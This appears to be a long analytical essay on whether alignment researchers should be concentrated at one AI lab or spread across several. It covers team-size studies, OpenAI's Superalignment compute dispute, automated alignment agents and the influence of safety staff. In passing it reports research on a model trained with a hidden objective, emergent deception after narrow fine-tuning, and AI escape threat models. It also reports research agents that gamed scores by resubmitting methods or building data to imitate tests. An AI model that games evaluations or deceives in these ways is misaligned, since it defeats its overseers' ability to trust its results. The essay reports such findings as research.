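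*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) challenges that defence. Larger teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later papers citing it will also cite one of them. This lowers the paper's disruption index even if it is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. This held whether they counted citations over two years or thirty, so Lin and colleagues can't defend the original finding by pointing to slow recognition.

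They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. The new index rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It was far better than the old index at separating Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs from ordinary work.

Their correction of the old index is persuasive, but the new index favors highly cited papers. Suppose 200 later papers cite a reference, and a tenth of the papers that cite a newer paper also cite that reference. The newer paper scores 0.73 against the reference if 1,000 papers cite it, but 0.04 if only 10 do, even though the share that also cite the reference is the same. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both collect many citations, which could explain part of both results. Huang and Xie checked that the length of the reference list alone couldn't sort the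 papers, but the number of citations is a more worrying possible explanation. They say they haven't shown what happens when a team adds an author.

Neither finding is a good enough reason to choose a lab. Even Wu and colleagues' original result had consistent exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the study's data covered only journals. Alignment research is mostly machine learning, which is also published mainly at conferences.

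There is better evidence for a different kind of narrowing, in which a field's leader discourages outsiders. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 star life scientists who died early. After a star's death, collaborators published much less in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. In the final version, Azoulay and colleagues (2019) added that these outsiders drew on different earlier work and seemed reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive. So a star can make collaborators more productive and discourage everyone else. This is a reason to want some alignment researchers outside the circle of the field's most admired figures, but only a weak reason to want them at another company,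 since a leader's reputation easily extends to other companies. Groupthink among people who share an employer is a separate risk.

### Universities and AI labs

Professors differ from lab employees in ways that affect these results, and the most important is probably secrecy. A German physicist in 1930 could write a paper with someone at another university, and an American biologist today can do so even more easily, which may be why colleagues in their own departments mattered so little to them. An alignment researcher at Anthropic can't freely show an unreleased model to a friend at OpenAI. For work that depends on such models, useful collaborators have to be at the same lab, so Waldinger's finding about coauthors supports concentration. For work on published methods and openly available models, an AI lab is more like a university, and being at different labs should matter less.

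Researchers at a lab also share much more than those in a university department. They may use the same training code, models and computing power, so some of the apparent benefit of having colleagues comes from these shared resources. Managers can move people between projects, which may let a lab put thirty people on one problem, as a university rarely could. Labs also work faster. Lin and colleagues think small teams' best ideas take a decade to find readers, which would be too late if dangerous systems arrived within a few years.

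The evidence suggests that no single exponent fits every case. An exponent above 1 is plausible for beginners, for groups still too small to cover their subject, and for secret work. For established researchers in a group of several dozen who publish most of their work, the evidence suggests an exponent closer to 1, and at exactly 1 the illustration favoured an even split. Nobody has estimated the exponent for alignment researchers, and one could still reasonably defend 1.1 or 0.95 from these studies.

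### Large and small alignment projects

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which has about 35 authors, most of them at Anthropic, is a well-known example of what a large team can do. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal, then asked four teams that didn't know the goal to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't inspect its internals or its training data, failed.

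The experiment's design required many people. Those who planted the secret goal couldn't also search for it, and if only one team had searched, its success might have been luck. Someone also had to build the model and the tools for examining it. Five people could have done part of this, but they could hardly have run the blind comparison of several teams. Anthropic later published an open-source replication of the model, so smaller groups could study a similar one without repeating all the work.

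*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, had eight authors, none of whom worked at a frontier lab. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, further on code with hidden security flaws. The model began giving hostile or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Few people had expected such narrow training to have such broad effects, and researchers at OpenAI soon investigated the cause. A larger team would probably not have helped much, because the work mainly required an odd observation, the persistence to follow it up, and access to OpenAI's paid service for customising its models.

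These two successes fit Wu and colleagues' picture of small teams that open subjects and large teams that develop them, but they were hand-picked and can't confirm it. There must have been many small groups that found nothing in 2025 and went unnoticed. Researchers outside the four labs should also produce a good share of the notable results simply because they made up 85 per cent of McAleese's count. The auditing project does show that some useful experiments need dozens of people and a developer's access to a model, and that a field with no large team would run fewer of them. But it didn't require all the large teams to be at one lab. Such a project could also need fewer people if AI agents take over more of the coding.

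### Counting papers

A simpler test would be to divide each lab's number of safety publications by its number of alignment researchers and see whether larger teams publish more per researcher. One forum analysis attempted the first step, counting safety publications. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, and used a Google model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work appeared to be falling steeply at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI.

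Readers soon found problems with the analysis. It had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results, including its work on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes traits to another through apparently unrelated data. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science that has little to do with its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a small part of its work. All three companies also keep most of the research that makes their models more capable secret, so outsiders cannot tell what fraction of their effort goes to safety.

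The safety share of a lab's posts can also change while its amount of safety research stays the same. If a lab publishes 20 safety posts and 5 others one year, then 20 safety posts and 30 others the next because it has launched more products, its safety share halves from 80 to 40 per cent. According to the analysis, something like this might explain Anthropic's decline.

Counting safety publications instead of shares avoids that problem, but what counts as one publication still varies. A blog post may report a week's work or a year's. According to the forum analysis, OpenAI seemed to set a higher bar for its blog than Anthropic did, and safety researchers at Google DeepMind had said that getting permission to publish was harder there. If so, a lab's total depends partly on its publicity and legal departments. Tests that a team runs on a model before release may never become a paper, although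 they could be the team's most useful work that year.

Dividing by staff numbers adds further errors. McAleese estimated the big labs' staff partly from their research output, so a lab that publishes little could seem to have an average publication rate simply because he assumed it had few people. Glass.ai's broader count for Olson's column doesn't have this flaw, but it includes people whose jobs never involve publishing research.

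Author lists are no better as a measure of labour. If we divide credit for each paper equally among its authors, each person on the hidden-objectives paper gets about a thirty-fifth of a publication and each person on *Emergent Misalignment* gets an eighth. The smaller team looks more than four times as productive per head. But members of an auditing team may have spent only a few days on the project, while a lead author spent months. Many papers also have authors both inside and outside a lab, so anyone counting by lab has to decide where to assign them.

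For a fairer comparison, specialists could grade a sample of safety results from each lab without knowing which lab produced them, and researchers could then compare the grades with the number of full-time researchers who worked on those results. The grading is feasible, at least for published work, but the labs would have to provide the staff numbers and have so far declined to do so.

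## Compute and model access for each researcher

In the illustration with sixty researchers, everyone had the same compute. Real labs differ in how much they give their safety teams, and an employer also decides which models' internals a researcher may study.

### What only a lab can provide

Much alignment research can be done outside the frontier labs. Several companies publish the weights of some of their models (the numbers that training adjusts), so anyone with suitable chips can retrain those models or examine their internal computations. But most of the strongest models are closed, and customers see little more than their answers. In the experiment with a hidden objective, the only team that failed was limited to this kind of access.

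Lab employees can study a model before its release. They may also be able to use checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during training, to find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared or whether a fix works on a model that has had little safety training. With permission, employees can change a training run and see how the resulting model behaves. An outsider can do the same with a small model but won't learn whether the result holds for a much larger one.

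OpenAI made a similar point in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said frontier developers were uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, while outside teams could explore ideas that didn't fit any one organisation's plans. The fund's grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get compute. OpenAI benefits if people believe that some research can happen only inside companies like OpenAI, but the claim is hard to dispute while the best models stay closed.

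A lab can also give access to people it doesn't employ. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules about scope and publication. If such arrangements last, access to unreleased models will become a weaker reason to take a job at a lab. But the assessors are there to check what the lab has built, so these arrangements won't replace employment for someone who wants to spend a year trying out new training methods.

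### Dividing a safety budget

Suppose a lab sets aside 6,000 chips for alignment research. Forty researchers get 150 each. If ten more join and the budget stays the same, everyone gets 120. Whether a newcomer lowers compute per head depends on how much extra the lab grants because of her:

(B + b) / (N + 1) > B / N exactly when b > B / N

B is the current compute budget, N is the number of researchers, and b is the extra compute a new researcher brings. Her colleagues are better off only if b is greater than the current average, B/N.

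If the company fixes safety's share of compute in advance, b is zero. If it budgets by headcount, b equals the average and everyone else's compute stays the same. A larger team gets more compute per researcher only when its size helps it win arguments, perhaps because it can now take on a project that managers want or has a senior person who can defend it at budget meetings.

This matters for concentration because a fixed budget works against the advantage of large teams. In the illustration, a team's output grew with its size to the power of 1.2. Now let each person's output also depend on her compute, raised to some power k. With a fixed budget, the team's output is

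N^1.2 × (B/N)^k = B^k × N^(1.2 − k)

and people in larger teams are more productive only if k is below 0.2. That is a demanding condition, because at 0.2 a researcher who loses half her compute loses just 13 per cent of her output. Someone who works mostly on theory might meet it. Someone who trains models for a living probably wouldn't.

With k at 0.5, halving a researcher's compute reduces her output by 29 per cent. If two labs have equal fixed budgets, sixty people split evenly between them produce 23 per cent more research than sixty at one lab, because concentrating them leaves the other lab's budget unused. If the compute follows the people instead, the even split produces 13 per cent less, as in the original table. So whether to concentrate or spread researchers can depend on how labs set these budgets, which they do in private. The most publicly documented case is at OpenAI.

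### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date", over the next four years.

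The team lasted less than a year. After it ended, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to the promised share. They said it got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between revisions, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

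Nobody seems to have defined the promise precisely. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of the compute in the final year. The table shows how much these readings differ. It gives the team's share of OpenAI's compute in each year, assuming purely for illustration that the company's compute doubled every year after the promise.

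| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute, so on any of these readings that amount becomes a smaller share of the company's total as the company grows. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule, because the four years don't end until July 2027.

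In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that, though another said the trouble had existed from the start. The team published a paper that December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

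Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days and later joined Anthropic. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or company shares, but Leike's public complaint supports their main point. None of them said exactly how much compute the team received.

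The sources also told Kahn that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. If that is right, b in the formula depended much more on one person's standing than on the number of researchers. A team of two dozen with a famous leader and a public promise still couldn't secure its budget after he fell out with the chief executive. That counts against the idea that a larger team automatically gets a larger budget, though a team of five might have received even less.

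### What labs have said since

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was devoting, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise of 20 per cent for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. His reply didn't include a figure for the current allocation. The next day Altman wrote, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

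The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence and described the new team as an addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting all that existing work towards the 20 per cent would make the promise far easier to keep. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could easily think the promise covered a fifth of all the compute OpenAI owned in 2024.

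In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same percentage, but as the extra compute used by OpenAI's new monitoring. This compute goes to operating models more safely, so the figure isn't evidence that alignment researchers have more chips for experiments. It does suggest that a lab will devote substantial compute to a safeguard it considers necessary.

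Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published the share of their compute that goes to alignment research. The claim in reply to Xu that Anthropic's safety teams probably get more compute per person is therefore still a guess.

### How much ten people might get

A forum discussion produced three estimates of how much compute a small group could expect without any promise from the company. It concerned an imaginary company with about 1,000 researchers, ten of whom are seriously worried about misaligned AI, while the company as a whole is not. The person who proposed the scenario estimated that the ten would get 3 per cent of the company's compute, after a colleague persuaded him to raise his estimate to that figure.

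The colleague started from 1 per cent because ten people are 1 per cent of 1,000. He argued for a higher figure because some of the group's requests would look reasonable to managers for other reasons. For example, the group might want to monitor how employees use the company's models, or train a model to give forecasts and advice.

Another participant, who drew on experience at Google, also started at 1 per cent but lowered his estimate to about 0.3 per cent. He reasoned that safety teams usually need less compute than teams that make models more capable, and that the company must value the ten people's work less than its other researchers' work, or those researchers would be doing safety work too. He thought ten unusually well-chosen people might get 1 per cent.

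The estimates therefore range from three times the average researcher's compute to less than a third of it. Another participant objected that 3 per cent was an enormous amount, probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment. Under the growth assumed in the table, 3 per cent exceeds the promised amount from the second year if the promise meant 5 per cent a year, but only in the fourth if it meant 20. Superalignment's difficulties make the lower estimates more believable, since the team had advantages that the ten hypothetical researchers lack. But they don't rule out 3 per cent, which is also far less than 20.

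Even 0.3 per cent could be a lot of hardware. Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Assuming chips take two quarters to go into service, it estimated that the compute in use worldwide was equivalent to about 12 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the three companies had equal shares, each would have the equivalent of very roughly a million H100s. A 0.3 per cent share would be 3,000 chips, or 300 for each of the ten people, though the real figure for research would be smaller because labs need many of their chips to serve customers. The participant who guessed 0.3 per cent thought useful safety work was possible with that much, so didn't consider the exact share very important.

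### Automated alignment researchers

Superalignment planned to use compute to run AI systems that would do alignment research. Anthropic has since tried this on a small scale. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), it had Claude look for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones, a problem close to the one in Superalignment's December paper. A larger study followed in August.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and tasked them with correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models.

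| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in a disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States something it has internally marked as false, under pressure |
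| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a separate monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one H200, another Nvidia chip. An evaluator then scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their scores and code. On each test, the score was

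fraction of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

so a method that raised a model from 0.40 to 0.85 would close three quarters of the gap to perfection. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they forbade the agents to copy good behaviour from Claude or another stronger model.

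According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of about 1,600 agent sessions. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate a test. Chen and colleagues excluded these sessions.

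The human comparison group was 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between humans and agents, because the humans had to submit a method without testing it, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure and could learn from each result. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On three of the seven failures, all the human ideas either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities. Their inventors might have fixed these problems after a single trial.

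In Anthropic's own summary, the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on whether averages or best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed something like 60 to 70 per cent of the gap, even though the researcher behind it had no chance to experiment.

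The agents' advantage came partly from compute. At half an hour each, 150 methods take 75 hours to train on one chip. Chen and colleagues trained each human idea three times, which takes an hour and a half. We can't tell from the study how people would have done with fifty times as much compute.

Most of this work needed no private access, because the models were public, customers could pay to use Claude, and Anthropic has released the software that ran the agents. One further test did need a lab. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, correct an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, and with around 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive, but the comparison covers only the ten failures, and Anthropic trains its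 products to avoid many others.

### If compute becomes scarcer than people

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid each human. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. When proposals are that cheap, the limit is how many a lab can afford to test, especially on its largest models.

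This corresponds to a higher k in the earlier formula. If k reaches 1, doubling a team on a fixed budget raises its output by only 15 per cent, while doubling the budget doubles its output. The number of alignment researchers at a lab is then a poor measure of how much research it does, and an additional researcher contributes mainly through the compute she can obtain and how well she directs it.

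Suppose ten people can join either a lab whose alignment team has 10,000 chips or one that spends nothing on alignment. If the first lab's alignment budget doesn't change, they will mostly use chips that their colleagues' agents would have used anyway. If the second lab gives them 1,000 chips, the field gains 1,000. Scarce compute therefore favours spreading researchers out, provided that the second lab delivers the chips. OpenAI's record is a reason to get more than a promise. If only one lab will give alignment research a serious budget, scarce compute favours placing researchers there, though perhaps fewer than it has now.

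Automation may also narrow the range of ideas, whichever lab researchers work at. Anthropic reports that 98 per cent of the agents' proposals on sycophancy used one published technique. Labs that rely on similar agents could run the same experiments. In this study, the variety of proposals was unrelated to performance, but the agents were improving known methods for problems that researchers already knew how to measure.

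The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is important because some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. On tasks where people can't easily judge the answer, an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed, and more compute would produce more of them. Those tasks still need people who can recognise a bad result, so the evidence about colleagues and mentors still matters for them.

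## What safety staff can change inside a lab

In the illustration with sixty researchers, ten people at a lab were assumed to achieve half of everything that safety staff could do for that lab's own models. Buck Shlegeris happened to choose the same number in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), where he considered what a few worried employees could achieve at a company that mostly ignores them. He works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that looks for ways to use AI systems safely even when nobody can be sure they are aligned.

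### Ten people at a careless company

*Ten people on the inside* describes four kinds of AI developer, which differ in how far they will go to prevent harm from misaligned AI. The most careful kind wants less than a 1 per cent chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 per cent even if a model tries hard to get around the safety measures. Competition will probably keep companies from meeting that standard, according to the piece. A "rushed reasonable developer" means well but is too hurried to be thorough. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The last kind is fighting for its existence and thinks losing to its own AIs would be no worse than losing to its enemy, so it accepts far larger risks.

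The ten people work for a rushed unreasonable developer, which occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. As at many startups, employees can work on more or less what they choose, so nobody stops the ten from working on safety. But they have little political capital, and can continue only while tolerating them is easier for the company than firing them.

The ten safety staff have little compute, so any measure they propose must use little of it. It must also require almost nothing of other teams, because the company will drop a measure that hinders another team. The ten can make their own part of the work as complicated as they like, provided that other teams barely notice it.

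Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the company's risk substantially, and he would like every major developer to have at least some staff like this. He expects far more worried people outside such a company than inside it, so outsiders could make the ten more effective by preparing work for them. If several companies are about equally advanced and some are careful, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave general research to the careful companies. If the careless company is ahead of everyone, the careful ones should consider doing research that it can adopt.

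He made an exception for Anthropic. He wrote that many people there will try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more person adds much less of this kind of benefit. He gave no figures, but the curve for local use in the earlier illustration also shows diminishing returns. On that curve, a lab's first researcher adds about 23 times as much as its forty-first. He also wrote that joining Anthropic might still make sense for someone whose research other labs could use.

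A reader asked whether this meant that fewer safety people should quit leading labs in protest. Shlegeris replied that most of those he had spoken to had left because they found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. He usually advises people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills.

Another commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that the departures are evidence, because the people who left knew from the inside how much they could change and concluded that it wasn't enough. That is a fair point, but it covers only those who left. Someone who improves a careless company has good reason to keep quiet about it, so outsiders will hear more about the failures.

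### Why ten might achieve very little

Several replies came from people with experience of large companies. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can), objected most forcefully. He thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. A large AI product has to meet many constraints, and even asking another team for information takes some of that team's time. He later made an exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact, which would inconvenience only a few people.

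Another commenter agreed with Shah and explained why engineers are reluctant to change existing systems. Once a system works, even barely, its builders move on to something else. Anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit large enough to justify the risk of breaking it.

Someone else worried that a company might deliberately keep its departments apart, which would stop a safety team from finding out what the others were doing. Shah replied that, in his view, information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, and companies have to work to prevent this. He bet that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree with him than disagree, but admitted that he might be generalising too much from Google. One of his opponents thought he was, because Google's systems are more complicated than most.

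His third objection was that a very well-chosen group of ten might accomplish something, but ten AGI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. A defender of the scenario conceded that some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual among AI safety people though not unknown. A training programme that selects graduates for research ability alone can therefore place ten of them at a careless company without sending anyone who knows how to get a safety measure adopted there.

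Other replies to *Ten people on the inside* described how the company could respond. It might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it decides they cause trouble. It might block the publication of evidence that its models are dangerous. If AI systems take over most of the work, a small trusted group could also run the company's riskiest project without telling the ten that it exists.

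Shlegeris thinks the curve for local use rises steeply from the first few people, while Shah thinks it stays almost flat unless those people can impose burdens on their colleagues. Shah knows far more about getting things done at a large lab, but the company in the scenario runs like a startup, so his experience may not fully apply. They agree that safety staff are limited mainly by how much inconvenience the rest of the company will tolerate. Hiring an eleventh person doesn't change that by itself. It could change if enough people came to see a safety check as a normal part of the job.

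### When a minority changes what everyone does

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on how large a minority must be to change a norm. The experiment divided 194 people, recruited online, into ten groups. In each round, group members met in pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if they proposed the same name. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, yet each group soon settled on one name.

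Centola and colleagues then added people who secretly worked for them and always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. These committed people made up about 15 to 35 per cent of a group. Most of the others switched to the new name when the committed people were about a quarter of the group or more, and the old name survived when they were fewer. In one case, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

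A simplified version of the process shows how such a jump can happen. Suppose everyone remembers their last five partners and uses whichever name most of them used. Let c be the share of the group that is committed to the new name and x the share using it at the moment. Then

next x = c + (1 − c) × P(x)

P(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

where P(x) is the chance that at least three of five partners used the new name. At the start only the committed people use it, so x equals c. If c is 15 per cent, a few others switch and x settles at about 20 per cent. If c is 20 per cent, each set of converts brings in more, until everyone has switched. The tipping point here is between 16 and 17 per cent. Longer memories would raise it, because a chance run of meetings with the minority would then have less effect.

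By this standard, safety staff are far too few to change a whole company. Glass.ai counted 373 of them at four labs, about 3.4 per cent of employees. Even if they all worked for one company, they would make up a quarter of it only if it had fewer than 1,500 people. But the relevant group may be smaller than the company. Three people are a quarter of an executive committee of twelve, and five are a quarter of a team of twenty.

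The threshold also affects where a company should put its safety staff. Suppose it has 50 teams of 20 researchers, and 50 of the 1,000 researchers are committed to safety. Putting one in each team makes them 5 per cent of every team, which the experiment suggests is too few to change any team's habits. Putting five in each of ten teams makes them 25 per cent of those teams, which might be enough, but leaves the other forty teams with none. The second arrangement is better if those ten teams make most of the dangerous decisions.

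The experiment is a poor model of a lab in other respects. Its players had no reason to prefer one name to another and gained only by agreeing, whereas an engineer who accepts a slow safety test may miss a deadline. No player had the power to overrule the others, as a chief executive does, or to dismiss the committed minority for refusing to compromise. Habits that depend on what colleagues expect, such as reporting a strange test result, may spread roughly as the names did in the experiment. Canceling a product launch probably works differently, since a few managers make that decision. Other employees also care about safety, so the committed group may be larger than the safety staff.

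### One good lab, or a good team at every lab

Ray made a similar threshold argument in the replies to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*. He is the outsider who thought Anthropic could reach a good enough safety culture and Google DeepMind could not. He reasoned that a company's decision-making can be "fake", meaning that it can hold meetings, write policies and consult experts while doing whatever its incentives favour. He thought this happens by default, and that a company can avoid it only if enough people understand the danger. At DeepMind, he thought, such people were spread too thinly among many others.

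He said that to change his mind, someone at DeepMind would have to convince him in person that they understood how decisions become fake and still thought the company could be fixed. He recognised that confidentiality would make this hard to do in public. His standard for Anthropic was that it spend some of its public standing on explaining why the danger is hard to avoid, and plan for more than a brief pause. He wanted Anthropic, in at least some circumstances, to argue strongly for governments to shut down AI development worldwide for twenty years or more.

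A supporter of Google DeepMind's team answered that it is important for every lab building AGI to have a good safety team. Another participant argued that a few more researchers at DeepMind wouldn't solve the race between companies or make it worse. There was also doubt about how much DeepMind's leaders could decide, since Google ultimately controls the company.

Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that DeepMind's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to running fast and speaking several languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advises people who want such a change to treat the company as apathetic rather than hostile, spell out exactly what to do, and show that it won't hurt anything else the company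 cares about.

Shah doesn't think DeepMind is indifferent to safety. The company has funded an AGI safety team since before he joined, although it didn't have to. It also tests each model for immediate harms, such as helping a user write a suicide note, and won't launch the model if the results are bad enough. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in what makes AI systems safe at a technical level. He leads one of those teams, so he has an interest in believing this, but he has also seen many proposals succeed and fail.

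Whether another person would help DeepMind depends on why it makes so few safety changes. If each version of Gemini can include only a few changes, a larger team will mostly produce a longer queue. If the limit is the work of checking each change for side effects, a larger team can make more changes. Shah's account at least partly supports the second explanation. He said his team has plenty of ideas and increasingly needs software engineers who will "do the obvious thing and land it". The researcher Xu wrote about is a different kind of recruit, and she would be less useful to DeepMind if she only wanted to write papers.

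The argument that Anthropic is easier to influence because it is smaller has also weakened since 2024. It now has more than 5,000 employees, well past the size at which Shah expects information to flow badly. It may still have a larger share of people who care about safety. But someone who joins today can't assume she can talk to everyone involved in a decision, as she might at a company of a few hundred.

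Ray and Shah have different kinds of influence in mind. Ray wants a company that would give up a lead, which depends on its leaders and perhaps its whole culture. Shah wants a steady supply of technical improvements, which a competent team can deliver at a company with mixed motives. The evidence that DeepMind could not become such a company as Ray wants is one outsider's judgement, while Shah's account gives good reason to think that more staff would produce more technical improvements there. A researcher who doubts that she can change any company's priorities should therefore give more weight to Shah's view.

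### OpenAI's safety teams after Superalignment

Recent decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough test of what gives safety staff influence. If the number of safety staff matters most, a lab would become less careful as its safety teams shrink. If formal authority matters most, the lab's behaviour would depend on who can block a launch and whom the safety staff report to. If outside pressure matters most, the lab would react to accidents, rivals and governments, whatever its staff want.

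OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since it disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining members |
| By February 2026 | Mission alignment | OpenAI disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams generally | OpenAI placed them under a new vice president of research and safety |
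| By August 2026 | Preparedness | OpenAI reportedly broke it up and moved the work to other teams |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. He thought those who left were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He was a critic of OpenAI and his figures are approximate, but the August figure fits McAleese's estimate of 15 technical safety researchers there in 2025.

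Thirty people is three times the group in Shlegeris's scenario, yet Superalignment, the largest safety team among them, couldn't get the compute OpenAI had promised it. The team needed a great deal of hardware that other teams also wanted, so this fits his prediction that a company which doesn't share its safety staff's worries will refuse their expensive requests. It also suggests that a few dozen people are not enough to overcome such refusals.

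OpenAI created the second team, mission alignment, in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Despite the team's name, this is a different job from alignment research. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Disbanding the team removed a group whose job was to remind colleagues of the mission, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's capacity for technical safety work.

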